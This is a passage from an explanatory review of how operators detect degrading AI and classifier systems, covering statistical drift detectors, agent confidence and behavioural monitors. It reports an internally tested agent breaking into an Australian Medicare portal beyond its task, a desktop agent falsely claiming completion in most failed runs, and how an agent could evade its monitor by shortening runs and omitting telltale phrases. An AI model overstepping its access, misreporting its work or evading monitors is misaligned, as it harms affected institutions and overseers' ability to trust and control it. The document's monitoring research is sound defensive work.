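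The other condition allows doctors to use information that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looks. It requires that, at each level of predicted risk,

risk among all patients − risk among untreated patients

stays the same over time. Both risks here are those under standard care. Suppose 30% of all patients at this level would become ill, but only 20% of those whom doctors leave untreated do. If the second figure rises to 28%, the first must have risen to 38%. The monitor doesn't need to know the ten-point gap, because the gap cancels out when it compares one period with another. However, if doctors become better at recognising which patients need treatment, the gap itself changes, and the monitor can mistake this for a change in the model.

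There must also be enough untreated patients. If doctors trust the model so much that they treat almost everyone with a high predicted risk, few outcomes remain to show that the predictions have become wrong. Feng and colleagues simulated how such over-trust can delay detection. They also applied their monitor to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm about an unchanged version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

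A bank has a similar problem with payments it blocks, since a blocked payment can't lead to a disputed charge. It could let a small random share of suspicious payments through to learn what happens. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment for the same purpose, so it has to rely on one of the two conditions.

### Graders who disagree

Counting failures also requires agreement on what a failure is. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, point out that in fields such as auditing, correctness often depends on professional judgment. Human reviewers disagree about borderline cases, and language-model graders can score the same work differently from one run to the next.

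The effect on a monitor is easy to calculate. If graders recognise a share *s* of real failures and wrongly mark a share *f* of successes as failures, then

observed failure rate = R × s + (1 − R) × f,

where R is the true failure rate. Suppose *s* is 80% and *f* is 3%. A true rate of 2% then appears as 4.5%, and a true rate of 8% as 9.2%. The healthy system already seems close to its limit of 5%, and the rise looks like 4.6 points instead of six.

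As long as *s* and *f* stay the same, grading errors make a rise look smaller but can't create one. They therefore affect a test that compares deployment with development, like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, less than one that uses a fixed limit, provided the same graders judge outcomes from both periods. If a stricter team replaces them and wrongly fails 6% of successes, the observed failure rate rises from 4.5% to 7.5% even though the system is no worse. Operators can detect this by having the new team regrade some old cases.

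Boston and colleagues ran an unfinished agent system for checking financial documents 220 times. For each of 100 fictional companies, they compared a run on clean documents with a run on documents containing one planted error. They ran another 20 companies on clean documents only. Their monitors, which used only fixed rules and statistical checks, missed the planted errors. They left out language-model graders because variation between grades would have made the results harder to interpret, so they did not measure how much graders disagree.

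The monitors' findings looked the same with and without the errors. The system treated every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 findings in every run, whatever the documents contained. Of 10,453 findings, the sorting rules sent 243 to people, and 220 of those arose because the simulator had counted hidden files as documents. A steady stream of findings is therefore no evidence that a monitor can detect a new failure. The researchers deliberately chose a system with known faults, so the result doesn't show how common this problem is in finished products.

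### Degradation that went unseen

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified AI failures by how they came to light. Of 36 incidents with verifiable public sources, 53% were silent, meaning they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This is a rough figure from a small collection, and public incidents aren't a random sample of failures. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, and those that ended in court may be over-represented.

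Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. Two recent incidents at AI companies seem to be mostly of the second kind.

#### Claude's answers in August 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Even if every one of those requests had failed, a normal failure rate of 2% would have risen only to about 2.8%.

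The harm was less evenly spread than that average suggests. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was divided sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message. Two other bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made a model overlook the most probable next word.

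User reports revealed the problem. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, although the fix took longer to reach some platforms.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so reports seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

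These reports were a form of outcome monitoring, since they were based on people's judgments of the answers. But they came only from people who chose to complain, so Anthropic could not calculate a failure rate from them. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A check for Thai characters in English answers is simple and doesn't require anyone to label the answers.

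#### The Medicare portal in June 2026

The second incident involved an agent that OpenAI was testing internally, but it acted on live systems outside the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

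OpenAI did not discover the breach until 11 August, 54 days after it happened by American dates, during an investigation of "misaligned model activity", according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age reports that the company's review covered billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI said the review followed a separate incident in July involving the company Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

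A record of the agent's own actions therefore revealed the breach, but people examined it only after another incident gave them a reason to look. The evidence had existed since June, unlike in label delay at a bank, where the outcome hasn't happened yet. Detection also depends on how failure is defined, because a grader who checked only whether the agent had found the spending figures might have counted the run as a success.

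Australia's own systems did not detect the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why. The agency that runs Medicare learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox on 10 September, 83 days after it happened by Australian dates. Staff first read the email on the afternoon of 11 September.

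## Whether language models and agents signal their own failures

Nobody can read billions of runs like those in OpenAI's review, so operators need a signal to identify those most likely to have failed. They can ask a model how confident it is, compute its confidence from its outputs, or watch how it behaves.

### How operators obtain each signal

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. The operator asks the model how sure it is, after each step or at the end, and the model answers with a number. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that this works even with models available only through a company's interface.

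An operator can compute a language model's confidence instead of asking the model to state it. The model writes in small units called tokens and gives each one a probability, so the operator can average those probabilities over an answer. This requires access to the probabilities, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the interfaces of models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't provide it.

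An operator can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a common measure of disagreement, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. In *Read Your Own Mind*, the model's stated confidence performed worse than semantic entropy at equal compute. But repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed for every case, and an agent that issues refunds can't safely do the same job ten times.

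The software that runs an agent can log behavioural signals such as steps, delays, repeated actions and tool errors. This requires no access to the model's internals and no extra questions to the model. Some monitors also read the reasoning that the agent writes between actions, if the provider makes it available.

### Ranking cases and estimating a rate

An operator deciding which runs to check needs a signal that ranks failures as riskier than successes. This ability is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The operator needs calibrated confidence instead to estimate the failure rate from average confidence.

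A signal can have one property without the other. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its tasks and states 80% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. The network described earlier, which was always slightly less confident when it was wrong, ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated.

If the failure rate rises while average confidence on successes and average confidence on failures both stay the same, then

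fall in average confidence = rise in failure rate × (average on successes − average on failures).

If an agent's average stated confidence is the same when it fails as when it succeeds, a monitor of average confidence can't detect a rise in the failure rate, however many cases it covers. This is true of an agent that always states 80%.

### Stated confidence at the first wrong step

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured how much a model's stated confidence falls when it makes a mistake. Four models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they stated how confident they were in that step and that the whole solution was still on track. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others, to exclude errors on problems beyond its ability.

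Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution and without seeing the stated confidence. On 100 test solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85, and it agreed with a human check in 28 of 30 further cases. The final set contained 2,017 solutions with an error. The table shows confidence that the solution was on track. A dip is a fall in that confidence of at least ten percentage points from one step to the next.

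| Model | Average at the first wrong step | Average in error-free solutions | Dips at the first wrong step | Dips at comparable sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0% | 0% |

The largest gap between the two averages is 2.1 points, for Llama. If failed and successful cases differed in confidence by that much, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 8% would lower average confidence by about 0.13 points, which a monitor could hardly distinguish from noise.

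Confidence was also a poor guide to which steps were wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561 among steps at the same position in a solution. The models' confidence that a solution was still on track stayed almost the same as their confidence in the latest step, even though five steps that are each 95% likely to be right have only about a 77% chance of all being right.

The models nevertheless recovered from errors more often when their stated confidence was lowered for them. Theron cut solutions off at the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Phi-4 reached the right answer in 2.0% of continuations with 95% and 24.5% with 10%, while Llama went from 10.6% to 20.8%. After a correct step, the same change lowered Llama's share of right answers from 81.8% to 68.8%. An outside monitor that lowered Llama's stated confidence in this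 way would therefore increase right answers overall only if more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of its alarms were correct.

All four models are small, with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The results are therefore weak evidence about the largest current systems. Size alone did not help within the study. Phi-4, the largest of the four, was the least likely to express doubt, though it made only 66 of the errors.

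### Results in favour of stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models. It links this to their longer thinking, which often contains expressions of doubt such as "maybe".

Longer thinking can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models answered wrongly at every reasoning setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. Between the lowest and highest settings, it rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

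Developers can also train models to express doubt. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model initially gave almost all of its wrong answers with confidence above 50%. After calibration training, it gave most wrong answers with confidence of 50% or less, and its accuracy did not fall.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applied similar training to agents on long tasks. At each step the agent states how likely the whole task is to succeed, and the training compares that number with the eventual outcome. The reward is a proper scoring rule, so an honest probability gets the best expected score. One such rule penalises the squared distance between confidence and outcome. If an agent has a 70% chance of success, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%. The training turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal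 of success or failure in every environment tested.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. It also trains agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration.

These results show that poor stated confidence isn't inevitable. They don't free operators from collecting outcomes, because the training itself uses known outcomes.

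A developer's claim that a model is well calibrated may also mean that the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes calibration this way and lists it as one part of honesty. According to the summary, the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But a model can meet this description of calibration by declining to answer, which gives an operator no probability from which to calculate a failure rate.

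### Fifteen models on agent tasks

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and ranking separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models as agents on GAIA's 165 questions, which call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task they showed the agent its full history and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

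To measure calibration, they sorted the results into bins of similar confidence and computed

1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of results in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 1.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. On GAIA, however, the AUROC did not improve noticeably, and it fell in some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, so their confidence would not give an operator a better list of runs to check. Most models could still raise their accuracy on GAIA modestly by withholding their least confident answers.

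The paper describes the τ-bench results in two different ways. Its main text reports that ranking has generally improved in newer models. The captions of its detailed charts report that all agents were severely overconfident and that most models' confidence was no better than random at identifying failures, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. Both could be true if a few recent models account for the improvement. With only 26 tasks, the results for any single model are quite uncertain, even with five runs of each task.

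The researchers used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Agents looked much better calibrated on the verified tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. An operator who judges a proxy against faulty outcomes could reject a good proxy for the same reason.

### Claims of completion on desktop tasks

Agents also signal success or failure by how they end a task. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) examined how an agent ended 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. The agent used the model qwen3.7-plus in three stages to check whether each task was possible, write a plan and carry it out.

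The agent solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the failed runs, it ended by claiming to have completed the task, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. Six other failed runs reached the limit of 100 steps, and a content filter stopped the remaining one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

The agent claimed completion 331 times, and 80.7% of those claims were true. Since it solved 80.3% of all tasks, a claim was almost no evidence of success. The length of the run was more informative. Of the claims made within the first ten steps, 88% were true, compared with 41% of those made after more than 50 steps.

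The agent's reasoning often contained signs of trouble. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later claimed to have finished the task. Phrases about changing approach or making no progress appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs are longer, which explains part of the difference, but the phrases also appeared about three times as often per model call in failed runs as in successful ones.

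Kumar and colleagues ran the same tasks with a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which solved 113 of them. It claimed to have completed 214 tasks, and only 45% of those claims were true, but it also declared failure 142 times. They conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work but removed its tendency to report failure.

The comparison doesn't justify such a general conclusion, because the two agents also had different instructions. The stronger agent was told to use the failure command only for unrecoverable errors and not to question the earlier check that the task was possible. Seven impossible tasks passed that check, and the agent made a false claim at the end of all seven. In four of them, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then deferred to the check. When the same model was told to look for impossible tasks in advance, it refused 20 of the 27 impossible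 tasks and none of the possible ones.

The weaker agent may also have admitted failure too late to help. Its 214 claims and the 147 runs in which it used all 100 steps add up to 361, so it probably declared failure only when it had no steps left.

Confidence scores computed from token probabilities predicted failure little better than the agents' own claims did. For the stronger agent, they did no better than the length of the run. The researchers hosted the weaker agent themselves and had full access to its token probabilities, but their best measure based on these probabilities separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.687, and several behavioural signals did better.

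### Turning behaviour into an alarm

CURA is also the name of the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built. It reads the agent's logs, reasoning and screenshots without asking the agent anything. At each step it computes six signals:

- how often recent reasoning mentions a change of approach or a lack of progress
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
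- how far the next screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs
- how many tokens the agent produced
- how widely the run's steps are spread over different screens
- whether new screens are still appearing

The monitor puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up, with signs chosen so that a higher score S_t means more risk. It then updates a running total,

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5),

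which starts at zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose five steps score 0.2, 1.5, 2.5, −3 and 4. The total is then 0, 1, 3, 0 and 3.5. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. A single odd step seldom sets off the alarm, but a long series of slightly bad steps does. Because the total can't fall below zero, a good start to the run doesn't delay a later alarm.

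The researchers chose the threshold using successful runs that they had not used to build the signals. They started with a high threshold and tested whether it would flag significantly fewer than 10% of successful runs. They lowered it until it failed the test, then kept the last threshold that passed. This procedure gives 95% confidence that the monitor flags at most 10% of successful runs, and requires no examples of failure. The guarantee applies to false alarms in single runs, not to the system's failure rate, and it doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures.

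The table shows the results for three limits on false alarms, alongside those of a simpler CUSUM monitor that tracks only the number of tokens.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Median warning | Failed runs caught from tokens alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 27% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 34% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 38% |

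The researchers calculated these figures using the same successful runs they used to set the thresholds. When they repeatedly held back other successful runs for testing, the monitor caught 24%, 41% and 56% of failures.

How long the agent works accounts for much of the signals' ability to identify failed runs. Over whole runs, the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.802 and the researchers' combination of signals had 0.828, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the failed runs lasted no more than 23 steps, so a median warning of 31 steps means the monitor mainly catches long failures.

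The warnings came early enough to act on. In new runs of 70 failed tasks, the alarm triggered a call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, 38 times, and the agent solved 23 of the tasks. The agent also solved 23 when the stronger model planned all 70 tasks. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the researchers did not test calling the stronger model at random moments. When they reran the 46 successful tasks that the monitor had flagged, eight failed, which left a net gain of 15 tasks and raised the share solved from 80.3% to 84.5%.

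### Failures that leave no trace in behaviour

With the 10% limit, CURA caught 17 of the 28 failures (61%) on tasks that involved several programs. It caught only two of the nine in the web browser, and none of the three in the word processor or the two in the media player. The failures it missed were typically short runs with nothing unusual in them that ended with a confident claim of completion.

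An agent can also behave normally while carrying out a wrong plan. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that rested on mistaken assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 with the right content, and the researchers found nothing irregular in its behaviour either time. Someone has to examine the plan or the finished document to detect such a failure.

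The researchers also warn that an agent with a reason to avoid detection could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases. They advise developers never to train an agent against its own monitor. The 71 failures all come from one agent on one benchmark. For the weaker agent, adding the visual signals gave a worse ranking than run length alone.

Even where CURA ranks runs well, the share of runs it flags is a poor measure of the failure rate. Suppose it always flags 42.3% of failures and 6.6% of successes. By the earlier formula for imperfect graders, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 8% then increases the share of flagged runs only from 7.3% to 9.5%.

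Those percentages can also change with the system. When Kumar and colleagues applied the unchanged monitor to runs planned by a stronger model, its AUROC was still 0.717, but its false-alarm rate tripled. If that happened in a system that fails on 2% of runs, about 20% of runs would set off the alarm. An operator who still relied on the old percentages would estimate the failure rate at about 38%.

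## When the failure rate changes over time

The operator in that example reached 38% by taking percentages from before a change and applying them to runs after it. A monitor that counts outcomes can give a similarly wrong result if it averages failures from before and after a change together.

### Old successes in the average

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases at a failure rate of 2%, which gives 20 failures, and the rate then rises to 8%. After *k* more cases, the expected share of failures since the start is

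(20 + 0.08k) / (1,000 + k),

which reaches the 5% limit only when *k* is 1,000. In general,

cases needed = cases before the change × (limit − old rate) / (new rate − limit).

With these rates the fraction is 1, so the average reaches the limit only after as many bad cases as there were good ones. If a bank's classifier had worked well for a year, the average would take another year to reach the limit.

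Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has this weakness when it tracks the running risk, and so does the simple betting monitor. The gambler loses about 2% of her wealth per case while the failure rate is 2%, so after 1,000 cases she has less than a billionth of a unit left. If the rate then rises to 8%, she needs about 3,100 more cases to reach 20 units, compared with about 400 if she had started betting on the day of the change.

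A window avoids this because it drops old cases. The expected share of failures in a window of 200 reaches 5% after 100 new cases, however long the good record was. A window of 50 needs only 25, but it is much noisier. The share of failures in a window of *w* cases has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / w),

which at a failure rate of 2% is one percentage point for 200 cases and two points for 50. Three failures put a window of 50 over the limit, and a healthy system produces at least three in 7.8% of such windows. At 1,000 cases a day, successive windows of 50 would cause a false alarm about every 15 hours, compared with one every 80 days for windows of 200.

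Kuncheva (2008) considered a rise in the running error the most useful sign that a classifier is getting worse, but thought that researchers were still far from building a detector that was both reliable and sensitive. Since then, researchers have developed several ways to discard old data with less noise than a short window would produce.

### CUSUM and adaptive windows

CUSUM, the method that CURA applies to an agent's signals, also works on outcomes. It amounts to a simple change in the gambler's rules. Whenever her wealth falls below 1 unit, the monitor tops it up to 1:

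wealth = max(1, previous wealth × multiplier).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the floor of 1 into a floor of 0, which gives the running total described earlier. She can no longer lose everything while the system performs well, so she has at least 1 unit whenever the failure rate changes.

A CUSUM detects a rise in the failure rate much sooner than a fixed window. When the failure rate is steady at 5%, the window with a threshold of 22 failures raises a false alarm about once in 400,000 cases. That window takes about 2,500 cases to detect a rise to 8%, while a CUSUM with equally rare false alarms takes fewer than 900.

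Because the top-ups keep returning a CUSUM to its starting level, it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Its designers can't promise a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising one, so they use the average run length instead, the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* describes this as a trade-off, since detecting real changes quickly requires tolerating an occasional false alarm.

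Operators also have to choose the failure rate they want to detect. The gambler who bets on 8% against 5% loses wealth on average whenever the true rate is below about 6.4%. If the rate rises from 2% to 6%, her monitor may take a very long time to raise an alarm, even though the rate is over the 5% limit.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine the length of the window. Their algorithm, ADWIN, lets the window grow while nothing seems to change. As cases arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part in many different ways and compares the failure rates of the two parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part, and operators can treat that cut as an alarm. For parts with n₀ and n₁ cases, a common form of the threshold is

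√(2σ²L / m) + 2L / (3m),

where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), L = ln(2(n₀ + n₁) / δ), σ² is the variance of the outcomes in the window, and δ sets the chance of a mistaken cut at any one step.

With δ at 5%, if the failure rate rises from 2% to 8% after 1,000 cases, the difference exceeds this threshold after about 1,150 new cases, no faster than the running average. If the rise comes after 10,000 cases, ADWIN needs only about 410 new cases, while the running average needs 10,000. A longer record at the old rate helps ADWIN because it makes the estimate of that rate more precise.

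The scikit-multiflow documentation page *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN* describes feeding the algorithm a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one, although the algorithm accepts any number, including a proxy. ADWIN can raise the same alarm for a drop in the failure rate as for a rise, including a rise from 2% to 3% that the operators in the example would tolerate. A CUSUM built around the 5% limit ignores both the drop and the tolerable rise.

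### Confidence sequences that start again

If the failure rate is constant, all the intervals in a confidence sequence should contain it. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) points out that the intervals may still stop overlapping, and that an experimenter who then resets the estimate goes from high precision to knowing almost nothing. This is a problem for estimation but useful for detecting change, because if no single failure rate lies in every interval, either one of the intervals is wrong or the rate has changed.

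*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* turns this into two detectors. The simpler one computes a single confidence sequence from the start and raises an alarm when two of its intervals don't overlap. Its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but old cases dilute new ones, so a long good record delays detection of a change. The delay grows in proportion to the length of that record when it is short, and roughly with its square root when it is long.

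The other detector adds a backward sequence, which starts again after each new case and runs from the newest case to the oldest. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 cases with a 2% failure rate and then 500 with an 8% failure rate. The average over all the cases is about 2.3%, but the average over the latest 500 is about 8%. The detector raises an alarm when no failure rate lies in both the forward and backward intervals. Its average run length is at least 1/(2α).

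*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler procedure with a better guarantee. The monitor starts a new confidence sequence at every case, keeps all of them running, and raises an alarm when no failure rate lies in all of their intervals. The average run length is at least 1/α, and the cases don't have to be independent.

The average number of cases before a false alarm, N, is at least 1/α because a false alarm requires at least one sequence to miss the true rate. Each case starts one sequence, which has at most a probability α of ever missing the true rate, so on average at most αN of the sequences that start before the alarm ever miss it. Since at least one must, αN ≥ 1. An operator who accepts one false alarm in 100,000 cases sets α to 1 in 100,000.

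These detectors, like ADWIN, compare a system with its own past, so they miss a problem present from the first case, as does the test for any change that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried. Operators still need a fixed limit to catch such a problem.

### Restarting under drift and bursts

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) measured how well a confidence sequence that restarts every 2,000 cases follows a changing target. The sequence tracked the difference between two models' failure rates, because the task was to decide whether to replace one with the other. Balachandran simulated 429 streams with a smooth drift and 429 with a series of sudden bursts. The table shows how often the interval missed the true value, compared with a permitted rate of 5%.

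| Type of change | Never restarted | Restarted every 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth drift | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Bursts | 15.6% | 6.5% |

Restarting helps, but the table probably overstates how much. Balachandran compared the sequence that never restarts with a moving average, which its guarantee doesn't cover, but compared the restarted sequence with the average in each window. The figures for the restarted sequence are also shares of windows, while the paper's other results of this kind count whole streams. Each stream had 20 windows, so a rate of 6.5% means an average of 1.3 missed windows per stream.

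Balachandran attributes the excess over 5% to bursts shorter than a window. Shorter windows would track these bursts better but need more labels. Each restart also adds another 5% allowance for error, so the total can far exceed 5% over a long deployment.

### Five detectors on long conversations

A conversation with a language model may be too short for any of these methods. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on keeping track of budgets, stocks and similar records in 100-turn dialogues. Each turn had one question with an exact answer. When a model received the whole conversation, its accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. Its accuracy stayed far higher when it instead received a correct summary of the current records.

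Şenol tried five standard detectors: CUSUM, the related Page–Hinkley test, ADWIN, EWMA (a weighted average that gradually discounts old values), and DDM (which compares the current error rate with the lowest so far). Şenol applied them to correctness and several proxies, mostly averaged over 20 turns, and set their thresholds using dialogues of constant difficulty, so that at most 5% of those dialogues would cause an alarm.

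This failed with the full conversation because the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour also collapsed. In most configurations, no threshold on correctness kept false alarms below 5%. The proxies detected at most 11% of the difficulty changes Şenol had scheduled.

The proxies were also misleading. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score for the absence of contradictions fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with the wrong stock level in its records can reason from it consistently and repeat the same wrong answer.

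The dialogues with correct summaries were a fairer test, because only the scheduled changes affected accuracy. For each model, 18 dialogues contained a change and 12 did not. CUSUM on average correctness detected 6 of the 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on the contradiction score raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a change for Llama, but also in 6 of the 12 without one. For Gemma, it raised an alarm in 16 of the dialogues with a change and 3 of those without.

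Part of the problem was the monitor's design. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM that compared single turns with the first 30. It detected 13, 14 and 15 of the 18 changes for the three models when it used correctness, but only five, five and eight when it used the contradiction score. Outcomes were therefore clearly more informative than this proxy, although the correctness detector raised a false alarm in three of Llama's 12 unchanged dialogues.

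Şenol also calculates how large a change has to be before a window can show it. If the monitor pools *m* dialogues and averages the last W turns of each, the smallest fall in accuracy that it can reliably detect is

(z₁ σ₀ + z₂ σ₁) / √(mW).

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points with one dialogue, 10 points with six dialogues and 5 points with 18. These figures assume a single test. In simulations of the actual detectors, which test at every turn, the smallest detectable falls were about 50, 20 and 10 points.

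The models were not among the strongest available, so their collapse is weak evidence about current systems. The formula applies to any model. An operator who wants to detect moderate changes within 100 turns has to combine many conversations.

One of the five detectors, ADWIN, never raised an alarm because Şenol's version left the variance term out of its threshold. Correcting the mistake didn't change the conclusions.

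### Two worlds that look the same

Operators cannot detect some changes in the failure rate from proxies, however much data they collect. For example, if the petrol-station payments from the first section are honest, the classifier fails in 2% of cases. If criminals have replaced the customers and make exactly the same kinds of payment, it fails in 8%. The inputs, outputs and confidence have the same probabilities either way.

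A proxy-based monitor computes its alarm from those three things alone. Its probability of raising an alarm must therefore be the same in both worlds:

P(alarm when 8% fail) = P(alarm when 2% fail) ≤ false-alarm rate.

If operators limit false alarms to 5%, the monitor detects the fraud at most 5% of the time, which it could match by raising alarms at random. A second model or a judge doesn't help if it works from the same payments, because its verdicts are also the same with or without the fraud. It could help only if it had outside information, such as a police report about the new trick.

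The argument requires the two streams to match exactly, but most real changes leave some trace. For example, criminals might make their purchases at odd hours. However, a monitor can respond only to that trace, and Solozobov warns that criminals deliberately adapt while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones. Zliobaite (2010) had already asked which changes can be detected before labels arrive, in *Change with Delayed Labeling*.

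Balachandran uses a similar pair of worlds to calculate how many labels it takes to tell them apart. An old and a new model disagree on the same share ρ of cases in both worlds. In one world the new model fails as often as the old one, and in the other it fails more often by ε. Only the right answers to the cases they disagree on differ. A method that may be wrong with probability at most δ then needs an average of at least

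ρ² / (4ε²) × ln(1 / (2.4δ))

labels to certify the new model as safe in the good world. For 10% disagreement, a difference of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, that is about 53 labels. The formula gives a minimum, and in Balachandran's experiments the median was 327 labels for harmless updates that changed more than about 1% of the answers. A few hundred labels can thus settle a question that no amount of unlabelled data can.

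### Changes that proxies can follow

The two worlds differ only in their correct answers. Covariate shift changes the inputs instead, so proxies can work. For example, average confidence worked when the bank bought a travel-card business.

Gradual change can also make the problem easier. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes following the data in small steps, matching each new batch of cases to the most similar ones in the previous batch and carrying over their labels. When the performance estimate becomes too uncertain, the monitor prompts for new labels.

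Suppose criminals who spend about $200 per stolen card start reducing this by $10 a week. Each week's fraud closely resembles the last, so a monitor that matches each batch to the previous one can track it, even after the amounts reach a range where payments used to be legitimate. If the criminals instead switch to $20 overnight, their payments most resemble legitimate ones, and the monitor wrongly labels them legitimate. The method therefore depends on changes being slow relative to the time between batches, which operators can't confirm from unlabelled data.

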